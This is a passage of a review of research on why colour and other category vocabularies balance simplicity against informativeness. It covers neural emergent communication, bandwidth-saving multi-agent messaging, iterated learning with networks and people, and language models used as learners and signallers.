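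One possible answer, which Tucker and colleagues leave to future work, is that accuracy is a proxy for success at many tasks. A passenger who only has to help the driver keep the car straight needs just the words "straight" and "veering", but one who also helps with turning, parking and changing lanes needs words that give more information about the angle in general. If agents rewarded only for success at a wide variety of tasks moved towards the bound, training would not need a separate term for accuracy. The 2025 experiments do not test this because each rewarded a single task.

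Researchers choose the complexity penalty λ_C, and nothing in the simulation explains why one community would have a higher value than another, whereas the payoff precision γ in Imel and colleagues' simulations reflects the situation in which agents communicate. Tucker and colleagues, by contrast, argue that studies based on reward alone lack explanatory power, because they have to assume particular kinds of noise, reward or vocabulary size to account for the variety of languages. Both approaches rely on something outside the model to explain that variety.

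### Saving bandwidth

Engineers use the same principle for teams of robots, which often have to cooperate over weak radio links. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible per bit, and the messages don't need to resemble human words. Xiao, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Emergent Communications for Agentic AI Networking*, complain that most research on emergent communication pursues human-like features and overlooks limits on bandwidth and computing power.

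Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, simulated a search-and-rescue team of four agents on a grid, each able to see only the area around it. Their objective keeps the penalty on the information messages carry about what the agent observes, but the messages have to be informative about the reward instead of the state of the world. In the steering example, this would favour "straight" and "veering". Each message is one of 16 codebook entries, which takes 4 bits to send, and a separate gate in the network controls whether a message is sent.

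| Method | Success rate | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 13.8% | 0 |
| Agents share everything they observe | 35.2% | 2,800 |
| Bottleneck with continuous messages | 28.8% | 2,616 |
| Bottleneck, codebook and gate | 38.8% | 800 |

The bottleneck alone saved very little, so most of the gain came from combining it with short discrete messages and the gate. The agents sent many messages when they found a target or met an obstacle and almost none while simply moving about. Farooq and Iqbal also found that about 88% of the information in the continuous point z survived the step to a codebook entry. They tested the method on only one artificial task.

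Links can also fail partway through a message. In *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth*, Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to put the most useful information first. Each message is a list of 32 numbers, and the speaker produces each number taking the earlier ones into account. Training penalises any drop in the team's expected reward when the end of the message is missing. In a simulated inspection task with three agents, this method did best when 10% or 25% of each message arrived. When 75% or more arrived, CommNet, an older method that averages the agents' internal signals and has no bottleneck, did slightly better. The study used three training runs per method and a much simplified world.

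Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, saved bandwidth without a bottleneck penalty by separating the message from the network's internal representation of what the agent sees. A shorter message therefore did not restrict the information the agent could use for its own decisions, and performance held up well across several simulated tasks as messages shrank. They expect that information-theoretic compression would complement their design, but they have not yet combined the two.

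## Simulations of learners who inherit a vocabulary

In these simulations, vocabularies stay simple because researchers impose a complexity penalty. In real communities, they may also stay simple because each generation of children has to learn them again. A child hears a limited number of examples, and words that are too hard to work out from them will change or disappear. In their colour study, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier tested whether the need to be learnable and the need to be understood could together keep vocabularies simple without the penalty.

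### Passing words through a limited sample

People learn their language by observing others who learned it in the same way. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, calls this process iterated learning and reviews two decades of research on it. In the first simulations, from the late 1990s, an agent observed a sample of another agent's signals, learned which signals went with which meanings, and then produced signals for the next learner. Arbitrary pairings survive only if every learner sees every pairing, but regular ones can survive even when learners see only a small sample, because learners extend the pattern to cases they have not seen.

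Kirby calls the limited sample a bottleneck. It limits how many examples a learner gets, unlike the information bottleneck, which limits how much information words carry.

Suppose a learner sees names for 300 colours drawn at random from the 330 WCS chips, with repeats allowed. If all chips are equally common, the sample covers about 197 of them. A learner whose parent had a different word for every chip would have to guess the words for the other 133. If the parent had five words for compact regions of colour, the learner would see about 60 examples of each and could fill in the gaps easily. Rare words are also at risk, since a word that speakers use 1% of the time has a 5% chance of being absent from the sample and a 40% chance of being absent at least once in ten generations.

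Carcassi, Steinert‐Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021), in *Monotone Quantifiers Emerge via Iterated Learning*, note that copying can also fail because learners may have imperfect memory or reasoning, or because parents may not always use the same word for the same thing. The resulting errors tend to go in the same direction because learners share biases.

Griffiths and Kalish, in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, analysed the long-run effect of such errors when learners are rational. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability of each possible language before any evidence, and updates it with Bayes' rule. If learners then choose a language at random according to the updated probabilities, the probability of each language approaches its prior probability as the chain of learners grows. The amount of data affects only how fast this happens.

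In one example, learners adopt either a single word for green and blue together or a separate word for each. Before seeing any examples, they give the single word a probability of 60%, and each example they see points to their parent's actual system 90% of the time. If everyone in the first generation has separate words and each learner sees one example, 22% of the next generation adopt the single word, 54% have it after five generations, and the share settles at 60%. If each learner instead sees three examples, only 6% adopt it in the first step and 40% have it after ten generations, but the share still settles at 60%.

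A weak preference can also determine every learner's choice. If examples are right only 55% of the time and learners always adopt the more probable system, all of them choose the single word, because it still has a probability of 55% after an example of separate words. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes how transmission can amplify weak biases in this way over generations.

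Neural networks may not behave like these rational learners. Carcassi and colleagues point out that Bayesian learners who prefer simple languages will choose a simple one when they have little data, while a network with little data mostly keeps its initial disorderly behaviour. With more data, networks learn the patterns they find easiest, which may not be the simplest. Whether iterated learning makes a network's vocabulary simple therefore has to be tested.

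### Neural iterated learning

Carlsson and colleagues used an algorithm from Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, who designed it to produce messages with a regular internal structure. Each generation consists of one speaker and one listener, both new networks with random weights. In the colour version, a generation has three phases:

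1. Learning. The speaker trains on 300 colour-name pairs from the previous generation's speaker. The listener then learns by playing the signalling game with this speaker, whose weights stay fixed.
2. Interaction. The two play the same game, and both now learn from the reward.
3. Transmission. The speaker names 300 randomly drawn colours, and these pairs become the next speaker's training data.

The simulations use the same game as Kågebäck and colleagues, with the same payoff precision of 0.001. The first speaker learns from random pairs, so it inherits no vocabulary.

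The networks are small, with a single hidden layer of 25 units. Each stage of training takes 1,000 steps with 50 examples per step, so the speaker sees each of its 300 pairs about 170 times and is limited by the number of pairs rather than by the amount of practice. A run ends after 250 generations, or earlier if complexity and accuracy have each varied by less than 0.1 bits over the last ten generations.

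### Learning, communication or both

The researchers ran this process 100 times for each vocabulary limit from 3 to 10 words, and another 100 times with a limit of 100 words. The final vocabularies had a median efficiency loss of 0.07 bits, compared with 0.09 for the random-prototype vocabularies that had outscored real languages. All of the final vocabularies, including those from runs with the 100-word limit, fell within the complexity range of the WCS languages.

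To find out what each part contributed, Carlsson and colleagues ran the process without the game and then without the generations. Without the game, each speaker learned its words from the previous speaker and passed them on. The resulting vocabularies were quite efficient but tended to be simpler than human ones, and about 6% of runs ended with a single word for all colours.

Collapse is hard to reverse because once a speaker uses one word for everything, every later learner sees only that word, and nothing in the process rewards them for adding another. The figure of 6% probably depends on when the researchers stopped the runs, because a vocabulary that loses a rare word every few dozen generations can look stable over ten generations. Playing the game protects useful distinctions, because a speaker who has lost one can get a higher reward by making it again.

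When a single pair played the game without successive generations, in some runs it developed a much more complex vocabulary than any human one. The pair had far less training in total than a chain of up to 250 generations, but that is unlikely to explain the difference. In the experiments of Kågebäck and colleagues, the number of words rose steadily during play, so more play would probably have taken the pair further from human languages. Repeated learning therefore seems to limit the complexity of vocabularies.

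Carlsson and colleagues conclude that learning alone puts too much weight on simplicity and communication alone puts too much on informativeness. They suggest that the explicit complexity penalty that Tucker and colleagues use may not be necessary to explain the WCS data. The balance still depends on settings that Carlsson and colleagues chose, such as the 300 examples, the length of play and the payoff precision. They don't report how the final complexity would change with 100 or 3,000 examples per learner, so the match with the human range could partly result from these settings.

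Learning and play had similarly different effects in a simulation of a single generation. In *NeLLCom-Lex*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025) trained agents on colour names from a game that English speakers had played, then let the agents play for reward. The people had used 49 different names. A speaker agent that could see the alternatives used about 13 names on average after learning and about 35 after playing. Part of the initial drop is expected because the human total combines many speakers.

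However, play did not restore the English meanings. A word's typical colour was about 20 CIELAB units from the English one after learning and 47 after play. These agents did not teach a new generation, and Zhang and colleagues leave simulations with several generations to future work.

### From efficient vocabularies to human-like ones

Many efficient colour vocabularies look unlike those of any known language, so Carlsson and colleagues also asked which kinds their process favours. They measured the distance (gNID) from each evolved vocabulary to that of the nearest language in the World Color Survey (WCS). Evolved vocabularies tended to be closer to a human language than random-prototype vocabularies were.

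They then started the process from 302 of the random-prototype vocabularies that were efficient but resembled no WCS language. The average distance to the nearest WCS language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, below their 0.29 threshold for a clear difference. The median efficiency loss fell from 0.09 to 0.07. So the process does not simply preserve any efficient vocabulary it starts from.

In iterated learning, a vocabulary can change even when the change brings no immediate gain, because each new speaker starts from scratch with an incomplete sample. The chain can drift towards arrangements of colours that are easier for the networks to reconstruct. A population that always moved towards greater efficiency would be stuck in the earlier example of a ring of hues, because a gradual switch between two equally good vocabularies would make communication worse on the way.

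One limitation of these results is that human data influenced the evolved vocabularies. In every phase, the researchers drew colours according to the communicative need that Zaslavsky and colleagues had inferred from the World Color Survey. The random vocabularies had prototypes drawn evenly from the colour chart, so some of the difference in resemblance to human vocabularies may come from the need distribution. Running the same process with a uniform need distribution would show how much.

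The second limitation is that the distance is measured only from each evolved vocabulary to the nearest human language. It shows that most evolved vocabularies have a human counterpart, but not that most human languages have an evolved one. Tucker and colleagues measured the distance from each human language to the nearest artificial vocabulary, so their average of 0.15 is not comparable with the 0.25 here.

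The information bottleneck is most clearly wrong about languages with three colour words, for which it predicts a dominant yellow category that no such language has. Carlsson and colleagues grouped their evolved vocabularies by similarity, and the three-word ones fell into two clusters. The larger cluster resembled real three-word languages such as Nafaanra, and the smaller resembled the optimal vocabulary. This supports their suggestion that the real systems are good solutions that are easier to reach than the optimal one.

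The match was less complete for four-word vocabularies. About 93% of the evolved vocabularies were in clusters that resembled both a real language and the optimum. The other 7% had separate words for blue and green but no clear word for dark colours, a combination that does not occur in the WCS. With five or six words, every cluster corresponded fairly well to real languages.

### A single learner's path

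If repeated learning keeps vocabularies efficient, each learner's vocabulary might be efficient even before learning is complete. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* tested this with a model of how children acquire colour words. The model, a self-organising map, is a grid of 169 cells, each of which stores a colour and a word. When the learner hears a word for a colour, the most similar cell and the cells around it change to match that example better. Each example affects a large part of the grid early on and a smaller part later, so the learner starts with broad categories and refines them.

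The researchers trained 50 simulated learners on each World Color Survey language and scored their vocabularies against the information-bottleneck bound throughout. The vocabularies began with almost no complexity and little accuracy, then stayed close to the bound as they developed toward the adult language. When the researchers instead started the learners away from the bound by filling the grid with random values, the first few hundred examples erased those values and the learners followed the same path.

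Learners also trained on a rotated version of each language, using the rotation that put it furthest from the bound. They learned these versions less accurately, and their vocabularies stayed close to the bound throughout training. After 50,000 examples, the learned vocabularies were nearer the bound than the ones taught. This happened with the real languages too, but the effect was larger for the rotated ones.

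The researchers explain this by an alignment between how learners generalise and what speakers want to convey, which they call iconicity. The learner extends a word to colours that are close in CIELAB, and confusing those colours counts as a small error under the information bottleneck. The simple categories that the learner tends to form therefore also convey a lot for their complexity. Without this alignment, a learner's vocabulary could develop without passing through efficient ones. Numbers may be such a case, since models of how children learn number words often represent quantities differently from models of how people communicate about them.

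The model may also explain why human colour vocabularies lie only at the simple end of the bound. The researchers trained learners on 42 optimal vocabularies spread along the curve. Those in the human range were easier to learn than real languages, but learners did much worse once complexity exceeded about 2.5 bits, close to the highest value in the WCS. This limit comes partly from the model's design. A grid of 169 cells cannot store a separate name for each of 330 chips, and updating neighbouring cells together makes very fine distinctions harder to learn. The researchers acknowledge both biases and say that much more evidence is needed on how children in different cultures learn colour words.

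They conclude that learning alone may be enough to explain the evolution of colour vocabularies. Carlsson and colleagues' learning-only chains support this only in part, since they stayed efficient but became too simple. The two studies differ in the number of examples each learner sees. A learner who sees tens of thousands loses little, while one who sees 300 can lose a word for good. The self-organising maps also never taught a successor, so their small errors could not accumulate. Learning may explain why vocabularies stay near the bound, but not how people keep as many colour words as they do.

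### Which ingredients matter

Carlsson and colleagues say they do not know exactly which features of their process are essential. The process combines new networks in every generation, a limited sample, a fixed amount of training and a game, and they removed only whole parts of it.

Ren and colleagues studied some of these features more closely in a different task. Their agents named 64 objects, such as coloured shapes, with short sequences of symbols. The researchers held back some objects during training and tested whether the agents could communicate about them, which requires messages with a regular structure. They also varied which network started afresh in each generation.

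| Network replaced each generation | Success with 8 unseen objects | Success with 16 | Success with 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 13% | 10% |
| Listener only | 9% | 15% | 12% |
| Speaker only | 60% | 28% | 21% |
| Both | 85% | 76% | 56% |

Replacing the speaker mattered much more than replacing the listener, but replacing both worked best. It also mattered how long each new speaker trained on its predecessor's messages. Ren and colleagues measured how consistently similar objects received similar messages, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score in the last ten generations was 0.20 with 100 rounds of training, 0.94 with 2,000 and 0.84 with 8,000. Speakers with too little training inherit almost nothing, and those with too much also copy the irregularities. Networks learn regular patterns first, so stopping at the right time filters out the irregular ones.

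In this version, limited practice has the same effect as limited examples in the colour study. Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, note that most deep-learning versions of iterated learning do not restrict the number of examples. *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (2023) contains a proof, for a simple learning problem, that repeatedly training new networks on old ones reduces the number of separate components in what they learn. Replacing old networks with new ones could therefore favour simplicity even when examples are plentiful. Nobody has yet varied these features separately in the colour game and scored the results against the bound.

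Evidence from outside colour covers only part of the process. Carcassi and colleagues simulated words like *most* and *some*, which say how many things of one kind have a certain property. Nearly all simple words of this type are monotone. For example, if most cats sleep, and everything that sleeps is alive, then most cats are alive. *An even number of* is not monotone, and no language seems to have a simple word for it. Neural networks learn monotone meanings faster, and these meanings reliably emerged in chains of 300 generations, with ten networks per generation, that started from random meanings. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe this as the magnification of an individual learning bias. However, the networks never communicated for a reward, and the researchers measured monotonicity instead of efficiency, so the study does not test whether learning and communication together lead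 to the bound for these words.

Carlsson and colleagues also simulated only one speaker and one listener per generation, and the next generation learned only from the speaker's words. Children learn from many people, who may use words differently.

*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* examines larger groups, but not generations. Ten agents took turns as speaker and listener, and listeners also learned to imitate the words they heard. In one experiment, the agents had to pick one photograph of a face out of ten, and the researchers varied the number of available words from 2 to 500. With 10 words, the agents used all of them and succeeded 76% of the time. With 35 or more, they succeeded over 96% of the time, and between 31 and 35 words made up 95% of what they said, however many were available.

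Carlsson and colleagues also found that the number of words in use stayed in a narrow range when 100 were available. This stability depended on each agent both speaking and listening. When half of the agents only spoke and the other half only listened, the number of words in use grew from 30 with 35 available to 64 with 500 available. Imitation also affected vocabulary size. In a colour game, populations used about 9 words with imitation and about 20 without it.

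The researchers also added newcomers to populations that had already developed a language. Newcomers needed about 10,000 interactions to understand a language that had emerged without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 when imitation had been strongest. A shared vocabulary is thus easier to pass on, which links this study to iterated learning. But the newcomers only listened, so the study does not show how their learning would change the language for later learners.

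The study reports success, agreement between agents and the number of words in use, but these do not give the complexity or accuracy needed to compare the vocabularies with the information-bottleneck bound. Thirty-five equally common words could carry up to 5.1 bits about what the speaker means, or none if speakers used them interchangeably. The agents also chose their words with all ten photographs in view, so the same face could get different words depending on the other photographs. Scoring the vocabularies would require a model of how easily the agents confuse one face with another, which is much harder to specify than the distance between two colours.

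## Experiments with human learners and language models

Simulated learners have whatever biases their designers build into them, knowingly or not. To see how people change a vocabulary, psychologists run the same process with human participants, using a method called a transmission chain. Each participant learns made-up words for some items and then names all the items. A sample of these answers becomes the next participant's training material. Participants never talk to each other and gain nothing by being understood, so a change that recurs across chains must come from how people see and learn, or from the design of the task.

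### Colour words passed from person to person

Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, ran 30 chains of 13 participants each, using the 330 WCS colours and vocabularies of two to six invented words. Each participant saw six examples per word, which stayed on the screen while they chose a word for each of the 330 colours, so memory mattered little. Twenty chains began with words assigned to the colours at random. The other ten began with words covering equal slices of hue or lightness, to check that the starting point eventually stops mattering.

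The scattered words soon gathered into regular regions. To measure how much the vocabularies resembled real ones, the researchers used variation of information:

VI = H(W₁) + H(W₂) − 2 I(W₁;W₂)

The distance between two vocabularies is the information in each one's words that the other's words don't reveal, and it is 0 if both divide the colours identically. The average distance between the random chains and the World Color Survey (WCS) languages fell quickly, and from the fourth generation on it did not differ significantly from the typical distance between two WCS languages. Any orderly vocabulary would be closer to the WCS than a random one, so the researchers also rotated the final vocabularies around the hue circle. This made the match significantly worse, so the words had also settled in roughly the right places on the circle.

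All the participants spoke English, so the chains might have been drifting towards English. To test this, Xu and colleagues asked nine other people to name the chips with six English words (*black*, *white*, *red*, *green*, *yellow* and *blue*). These people's answers matched one another much more closely than they matched the chains' final vocabularies. The test is weak, however, because many of the chains had fewer than six words. Merging six equally common English categories into two groups of three would produce a vocabulary 1.58 bits from English, even though all its boundaries were English ones. The researchers acknowledge that a proper test would need participants who speak many different languages.

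### Simple or informative?

Carstensen, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Language evolution in the lab tends toward informative communication*, scored the same colour chains by communicative cost, which is the listener's expected surprise. They used a version of this measure that favours compact categories. Communicative cost fell along the chains, so the vocabularies became more informative as well as more like the WCS. In new chains that passed on words for spatial relations, it fell from about 5.8 bits to 5.5. The researchers suggested that learners may be biased towards informative vocabularies. If so, languages could become informative without anyone using them to communicate.

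Carr, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Simplicity and informativeness in semantic category systems*, replied that learning makes vocabularies simpler and that the pressure to be informative comes from communication. They first worked out what each bias would do to a chain. Their simulated learners name 64 items, arranged in a grid of 8 by 8, with up to four words. Each learner combines the examples D with a prior preference π by Bayes' rule:

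p(V|D) ∝ p(D|V) · π(V)^w

Here V is a possible vocabulary and w is the strength of the preference. For learners biased towards simplicity, π(V) is 2 to the power of minus the vocabulary's description length, the number of bits needed to specify rectangles that together make up the words' ranges. For learners biased towards informativeness, π(V) is 2 to the power of minus its communicative cost. The table gives the approximate description lengths and communicative costs of five vocabularies.

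| Vocabulary for the 64 items | Description length (bits) | Communicative cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Four words scattered at random | about 500 | 5.0 |
| Four words, one per quadrant | 39 | 4.2 |
| Four words in parallel stripes | 36 | 4.3 |
| Three words in parallel stripes | 26 | 4.6 |
| One word for everything | 5 | 6.0 |

When a chain starts with scattered words, moving to any orderly vocabulary of three or four words lowers both the description length and the communicative cost. Learners who care only about simplicity will therefore make a vocabulary more informative for a while, and can even drop a word without losing the whole gain. The cost rises above its starting value only when two words or fewer remain. In the simulations, the cost for chains of simplicity-biased learners fell at first and then rose as words disappeared. A falling cost over a few generations is therefore no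 evidence of a bias towards informativeness. The number and shape of the categories are better evidence, since simplicity leads to fewer words in stripes and informativeness to four words in quadrants.

The two biases also differ greatly in strength. At a strength of w = 1, the informativeness bias favors quadrants over scattered words by 0.8 bits. Before the learner sees any examples, any one quadrant vocabulary is therefore only 1.7 times as probable as a scattered one, and there are vastly more scattered ones. The bias changed nothing in the simulated chains at this strength, and Carr and colleagues had to raise w to 500 before the chains moved to quadrants.

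They then ran 12 chains with 224 participants. The items were Shepard circles, which differ in size and in the angle of a line inside them, with eight values of each. Participants practised invented words for half the circles, four times each, and then named all 64. Each chain ran for at least ten generations and stopped once two participants in a row gave identical answers.

Eight chains ended with three words, one with four, one with two and two with a single word. Of the ten that kept more than one word, eight distinguished circles only by angle and two only by size, and none divided them into quadrants. Over the first ten generations the vocabularies became simpler and easier to pass on, but their communicative cost stayed level because the loss of words cancelled out the gain from tidier categories. Carr and colleagues also fitted both kinds of simulated learner to the participants'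 answers, letting the strength of each bias vary. The simplicity bias at its best-fitting strength, about 1.4, fitted far better than the informativeness bias at its own, about 243. The fit left out a quarter of the participants, whose answers had little to do with their training, and relied on the assumption that people find rectangles simple.

Carr and colleagues argue that the earlier chains became more informative because both designs made it hard to lose a word. In the spatial experiment, participants saw every item during training, so words would disappear only very slowly. In a simulation of this design with simplicity-biased learners, the communicative cost fell from 5 bits to about 4.7 in ten generations, a drop as small as the one in the experiment, but it rose again over 100 generations. In the colour experiment, according to Carr and colleagues, participants had to use a fixed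 number of words, although Xu and colleagues describe the number as a maximum.

Colour is also a poor domain for telling the two biases apart. People perceive hue, lightness and saturation together, so the simplest colour categories are probably compact regions, which are also the most informative ones. Carr and colleagues chose circles because people can attend to a circle's size and angle separately, so the two biases make different predictions.

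Researchers also disagree about whether learning or communication makes grammar efficient. Fedzechkina, Jaeger and Newport (2012) reported that adults who learned an artificial language changed it in ways that balanced effort against ambiguity, and concluded that learners favour efficient languages. In some real languages, speakers mark a noun's grammatical role only when the listener could not guess it, for example when a verb has an unusual object. Smith and Culbertson (2025), in *Communicative pressures shape language during communication (not learning)*, studied this kind of marking in artificial languages and argue that the pressure for efficiency acts when people communicate.

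### The same chains scored against the bound

Communicative cost covers only one side of the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression*, Imel, Culbertson and colleagues (2025) therefore scored every generation of the colour and circle chains against the information-bottleneck bound. For colour, they focused on five randomly initialised chains, one for each vocabulary size, and report similar results for the others. These five chains have 13 generations each, and the 12 circle chains have between 11 and 35.

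For colour, they used the 2018 model, with need inferred from the naming data. The circles needed a new model. Imel and colleagues treated all circles as equally common and gave each a blurred meaning, in which the probability of confusing it with another circle falls with the distance

d = α (difference in angle)² + (1 − α) (difference in radius)²

At α = 1 people attend only to angle, and at α = 0 only to radius. Nobody had measured α directly, so the researchers tried 11 values and noted which one put each chain closest to the bound. The value 0.7 was best for six of the 12 chains, and they used it for all 12.

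In both domains, efficiency loss tended to fall over the generations, and the vocabularies became more like the optimal ones. Individual chains were noisy, and some never reached the bound, including the two that sorted circles by size. The researchers also compared each chain's final vocabulary with 1,000 versions in which the words were shuffled among the items. In each domain, all but two chains ended with a vocabulary that was more efficient than every one of its shuffled versions.

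Carr and colleagues had found no gain in informativeness in the same circle chains. The two results are compatible because losing words can raise communicative cost while lowering efficiency loss. If a chain goes from four scattered words to a single word, its communicative cost rises from 5 bits to 6, but its efficiency loss falls to zero, since a one-word vocabulary lies exactly on the bound. A bias towards simplicity can therefore reduce efficiency loss, just as it can temporarily reduce communicative cost.

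Imel and colleagues found that most chains ended with neither a single word nor the most informative vocabulary their number of words allowed. They settled in between, which suggests that people balance simplicity against informativeness, perhaps because a flexible bias towards being informative persists even when nobody is listening. But the researchers say this result could be an artefact of the experiments' design. The circle chains stopped as soon as two participants agreed, and the colour chains stopped after 13 generations with every example still in view.

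Beating shuffled versions is weak evidence of efficiency here, as it was with the container names. The choice of α also matters more than the researchers allow. At the fitted value of 0.7, a vocabulary that sorts circles by angle scores better than one that sorts them by size, and most chains ended up sorting by angle. The researchers argue that using a single value for every chain and generation cannot create a trend towards the bound, but a lower value would have made the same changes look like a smaller improvement. Imel and colleagues plan to replace the fitted value with people's judgements of similarity.

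They conclude that adult learners may be biased towards efficiently compressed vocabularies, and that transmission amplifies this bias. Griffiths and Kalish's theorem gives a reason to interpret the chains as reflecting learners' prior preferences, but it does not explain where those preferences come from. Efficient vocabularies also emerged in Imel, Futrell and colleagues' populations of imitating agents, none of which preferred compressed vocabularies. Participants in the laboratory chains were not rewarded for being understood, so the same mechanism cannot fully explain their results, but they did have to generalize from a few examples to similar items. Generalizing in this way might be enough to bring a chain close to the bound without any preference for efficiency.

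### Language models as learners

Large language models are another kind of learner, and researchers can run them through many chains at little expense. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) first asked 39 models from six families (Gemini, Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Olmo and GPT-2) to name the WCS colours in English. Each prompt gave the red, green and blue values of one colour and asked for one of 14 English colour words. The researchers then measured how close each model's vocabulary was to the bound and to the vocabulary Lindsey and Brown recorded from American speakers.

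Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to English, while many smaller models produced no coherent categories. Larger models did better, as did instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. Some models that did not come close to English still had human-like categories. For example, one Olmo model's vocabulary was closer to that of Mayoruna, a WCS language, than to English.

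To test whether language models do more than repeat what they have read, Imel and Zaslavsky ran the colour experiment of Xu and colleagues on Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. The prompt listed sets of three "features" with invented labels such as *Tovo* and *Feglu*, and never mentioned colour. The model then labelled all 330 chips one at a time, with its ten latest answers also in the prompt. The researchers drew six examples per word from these labels to put in a new prompt for the next generation, and repeated this for up to 13 generations. Chains with two to six words started from the same random examples as the human chains. The researchers also ran chains with 14 words, which required 84 examples.

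All four models moved from random labels to vocabularies near the bound, mostly within about four generations, and their vocabularies became more like those of the WCS. Only Gemini's vocabularies covered the human range of complexity, while those of the other three models ended at the lower end of that range. Rotating Gemini's final vocabularies around the hue circle made them significantly less efficient and less like human ones, but the results for the other models were less clear. Gemini's chains were more efficient than the human chains. In 20 chains with four smaller models, 19 collapsed to a single word and the other to two words.

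Imel and Zaslavsky ran a control with 14 words that helps separate a bias towards efficiency from a habit of grouping similar items. They replaced the language model with a program that gives each colour the label of the most similar example, judged by red, green and blue values. The program has no preference for any kind of vocabulary, yet its chains came closer to the optimal and human vocabularies than those of the three open models. Gemini's chains came closer still, so simple generalisation from neighbours accounts for part of the human-like result but not all of it. The human chains had no such control.

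Human text in the training data may explain Gemini's success. Imel and Zaslavsky think it does not, because the labels were meaningless and the prompts did not identify the items as colours. Those precautions do rule out copying English names directly. However, the items were written as three numbers between 0 and 1, a common format for colours, and the naming task had already shown that Gemini can translate such numbers into English words. It could have recognised the format and grouped the items into familiar colour categories.

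Two of the study's other results make this more plausible. Even the best models named colours badly when given CIELAB coordinates, which are probably much rarer in text, so the researchers used only red, green and blue values in the chains. Gemini also struggled with Shepard circles when each circle was given as a pair of numbers. The researchers suggest that this is because no text online connects such numbers with how the circles look. When Gemini saw pictures of the circles instead, it formed increasingly compact categories.

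In the circle chains, which had four labels, Gemini used both size and angle, whereas the people in Carr and colleagues' chains used only one or the other. Both sets of categories were orderly, but they suggest that Gemini and people differ in what they treat as simple. The researchers did not score Gemini's circle vocabularies against the bound. They say the source of the models' bias is unclear but might be the training data, the instruction tuning or the size of the model. A chain with colours in an unfamiliar coordinate system that the prompt explains would be a useful next test.

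### Language models as signallers

The models in those chains only learned words and passed them on, without using them to communicate. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had pairs of gpt-5.4-mini agents play a signalling game. The game used eight objects, each red or blue, a circle or a square, and small or large. In each round, both agents saw four of the objects, and the speaker also knew which one was the target. The speaker sent a short string of symbols, and the listener picked an object. Both were then told the right answer. Each game lasted 200 rounds, and random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

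The models' weights stayed fixed, so the agents could learn only from their prompts. Every agent saw the 20 most recent rounds. Talebirad and colleagues varied what else the agents could keep, and measured success over the final 50 rounds. The table gives averages over three games with 27 possible messages.

| Memory in addition to the last 20 rounds | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A public table of which messages had worked, compiled automatically | 83% |
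| None | 66% |
| A private notebook, rewritten every round | 65% |
| A private list of ten entries, edited one at a time | 53% |
| The same list plus a general note | 46% |

The agents with the public table did best, but the program kept that record for them, so they hardly had to establish a code themselves. The lists filled up with outdated, contradictory entries.

The notebook became useful when the number of messages changed. With 25 messages, agents succeeded 87% of the time with a notebook and 75% without one. With 64 messages, the figures were 76% and 58%. At this size, showing agents without a notebook more past rounds did not help. They succeeded 52% of the time whether they saw 20 rounds or 40, while a pair with notebooks succeeded 94% of the time seeing only ten. Each of these last figures comes from a single game.

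With eight messages, one for each object, both groups averaged only 54%. Some games went well and others stayed poor. If two objects got the same message early on, both agents had to discover the one unused message to repair the code, and they rarely did. Urn learners in partial pooling are stuck for a similar reason. Repairs were easier when there were spare messages.

Talebirad and colleagues present this as a failure of a prediction inspired by the information bottleneck, that a code works best when there are exactly as many messages as objects. But a vocabulary's complexity depends on how speakers use the messages, not on how many are available. The researchers measured how much information whole messages carried about the target, and found that it closely tracked how much they carried about the listener's choice. They did not compare the codes with the information-bottleneck bound, but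 the comparison would have been uninformative because the agents could tell the objects apart perfectly, so every vocabulary lies on the bound, as in the kinship study.

The success rates also partly reflect how well the listener guesses. With 27 messages and no extra memory, about three quarters of the objects shared their usual message with another object. The listeners still chose correctly two thirds of the time, because often only one of the objects that shared a message was among the four in view.

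Unlike in the colour chains, the agents could not have learned from human text which string stood for a small red circle. But the objects came with English descriptions, and the speaker was told to reuse the same code for the same object and give different objects distinct codes. Urn learners and neural networks have to discover all of this from reward. The study therefore measures how well pretrained agents can maintain a code they already know they need. It used one small model and, in most conditions, a single game.
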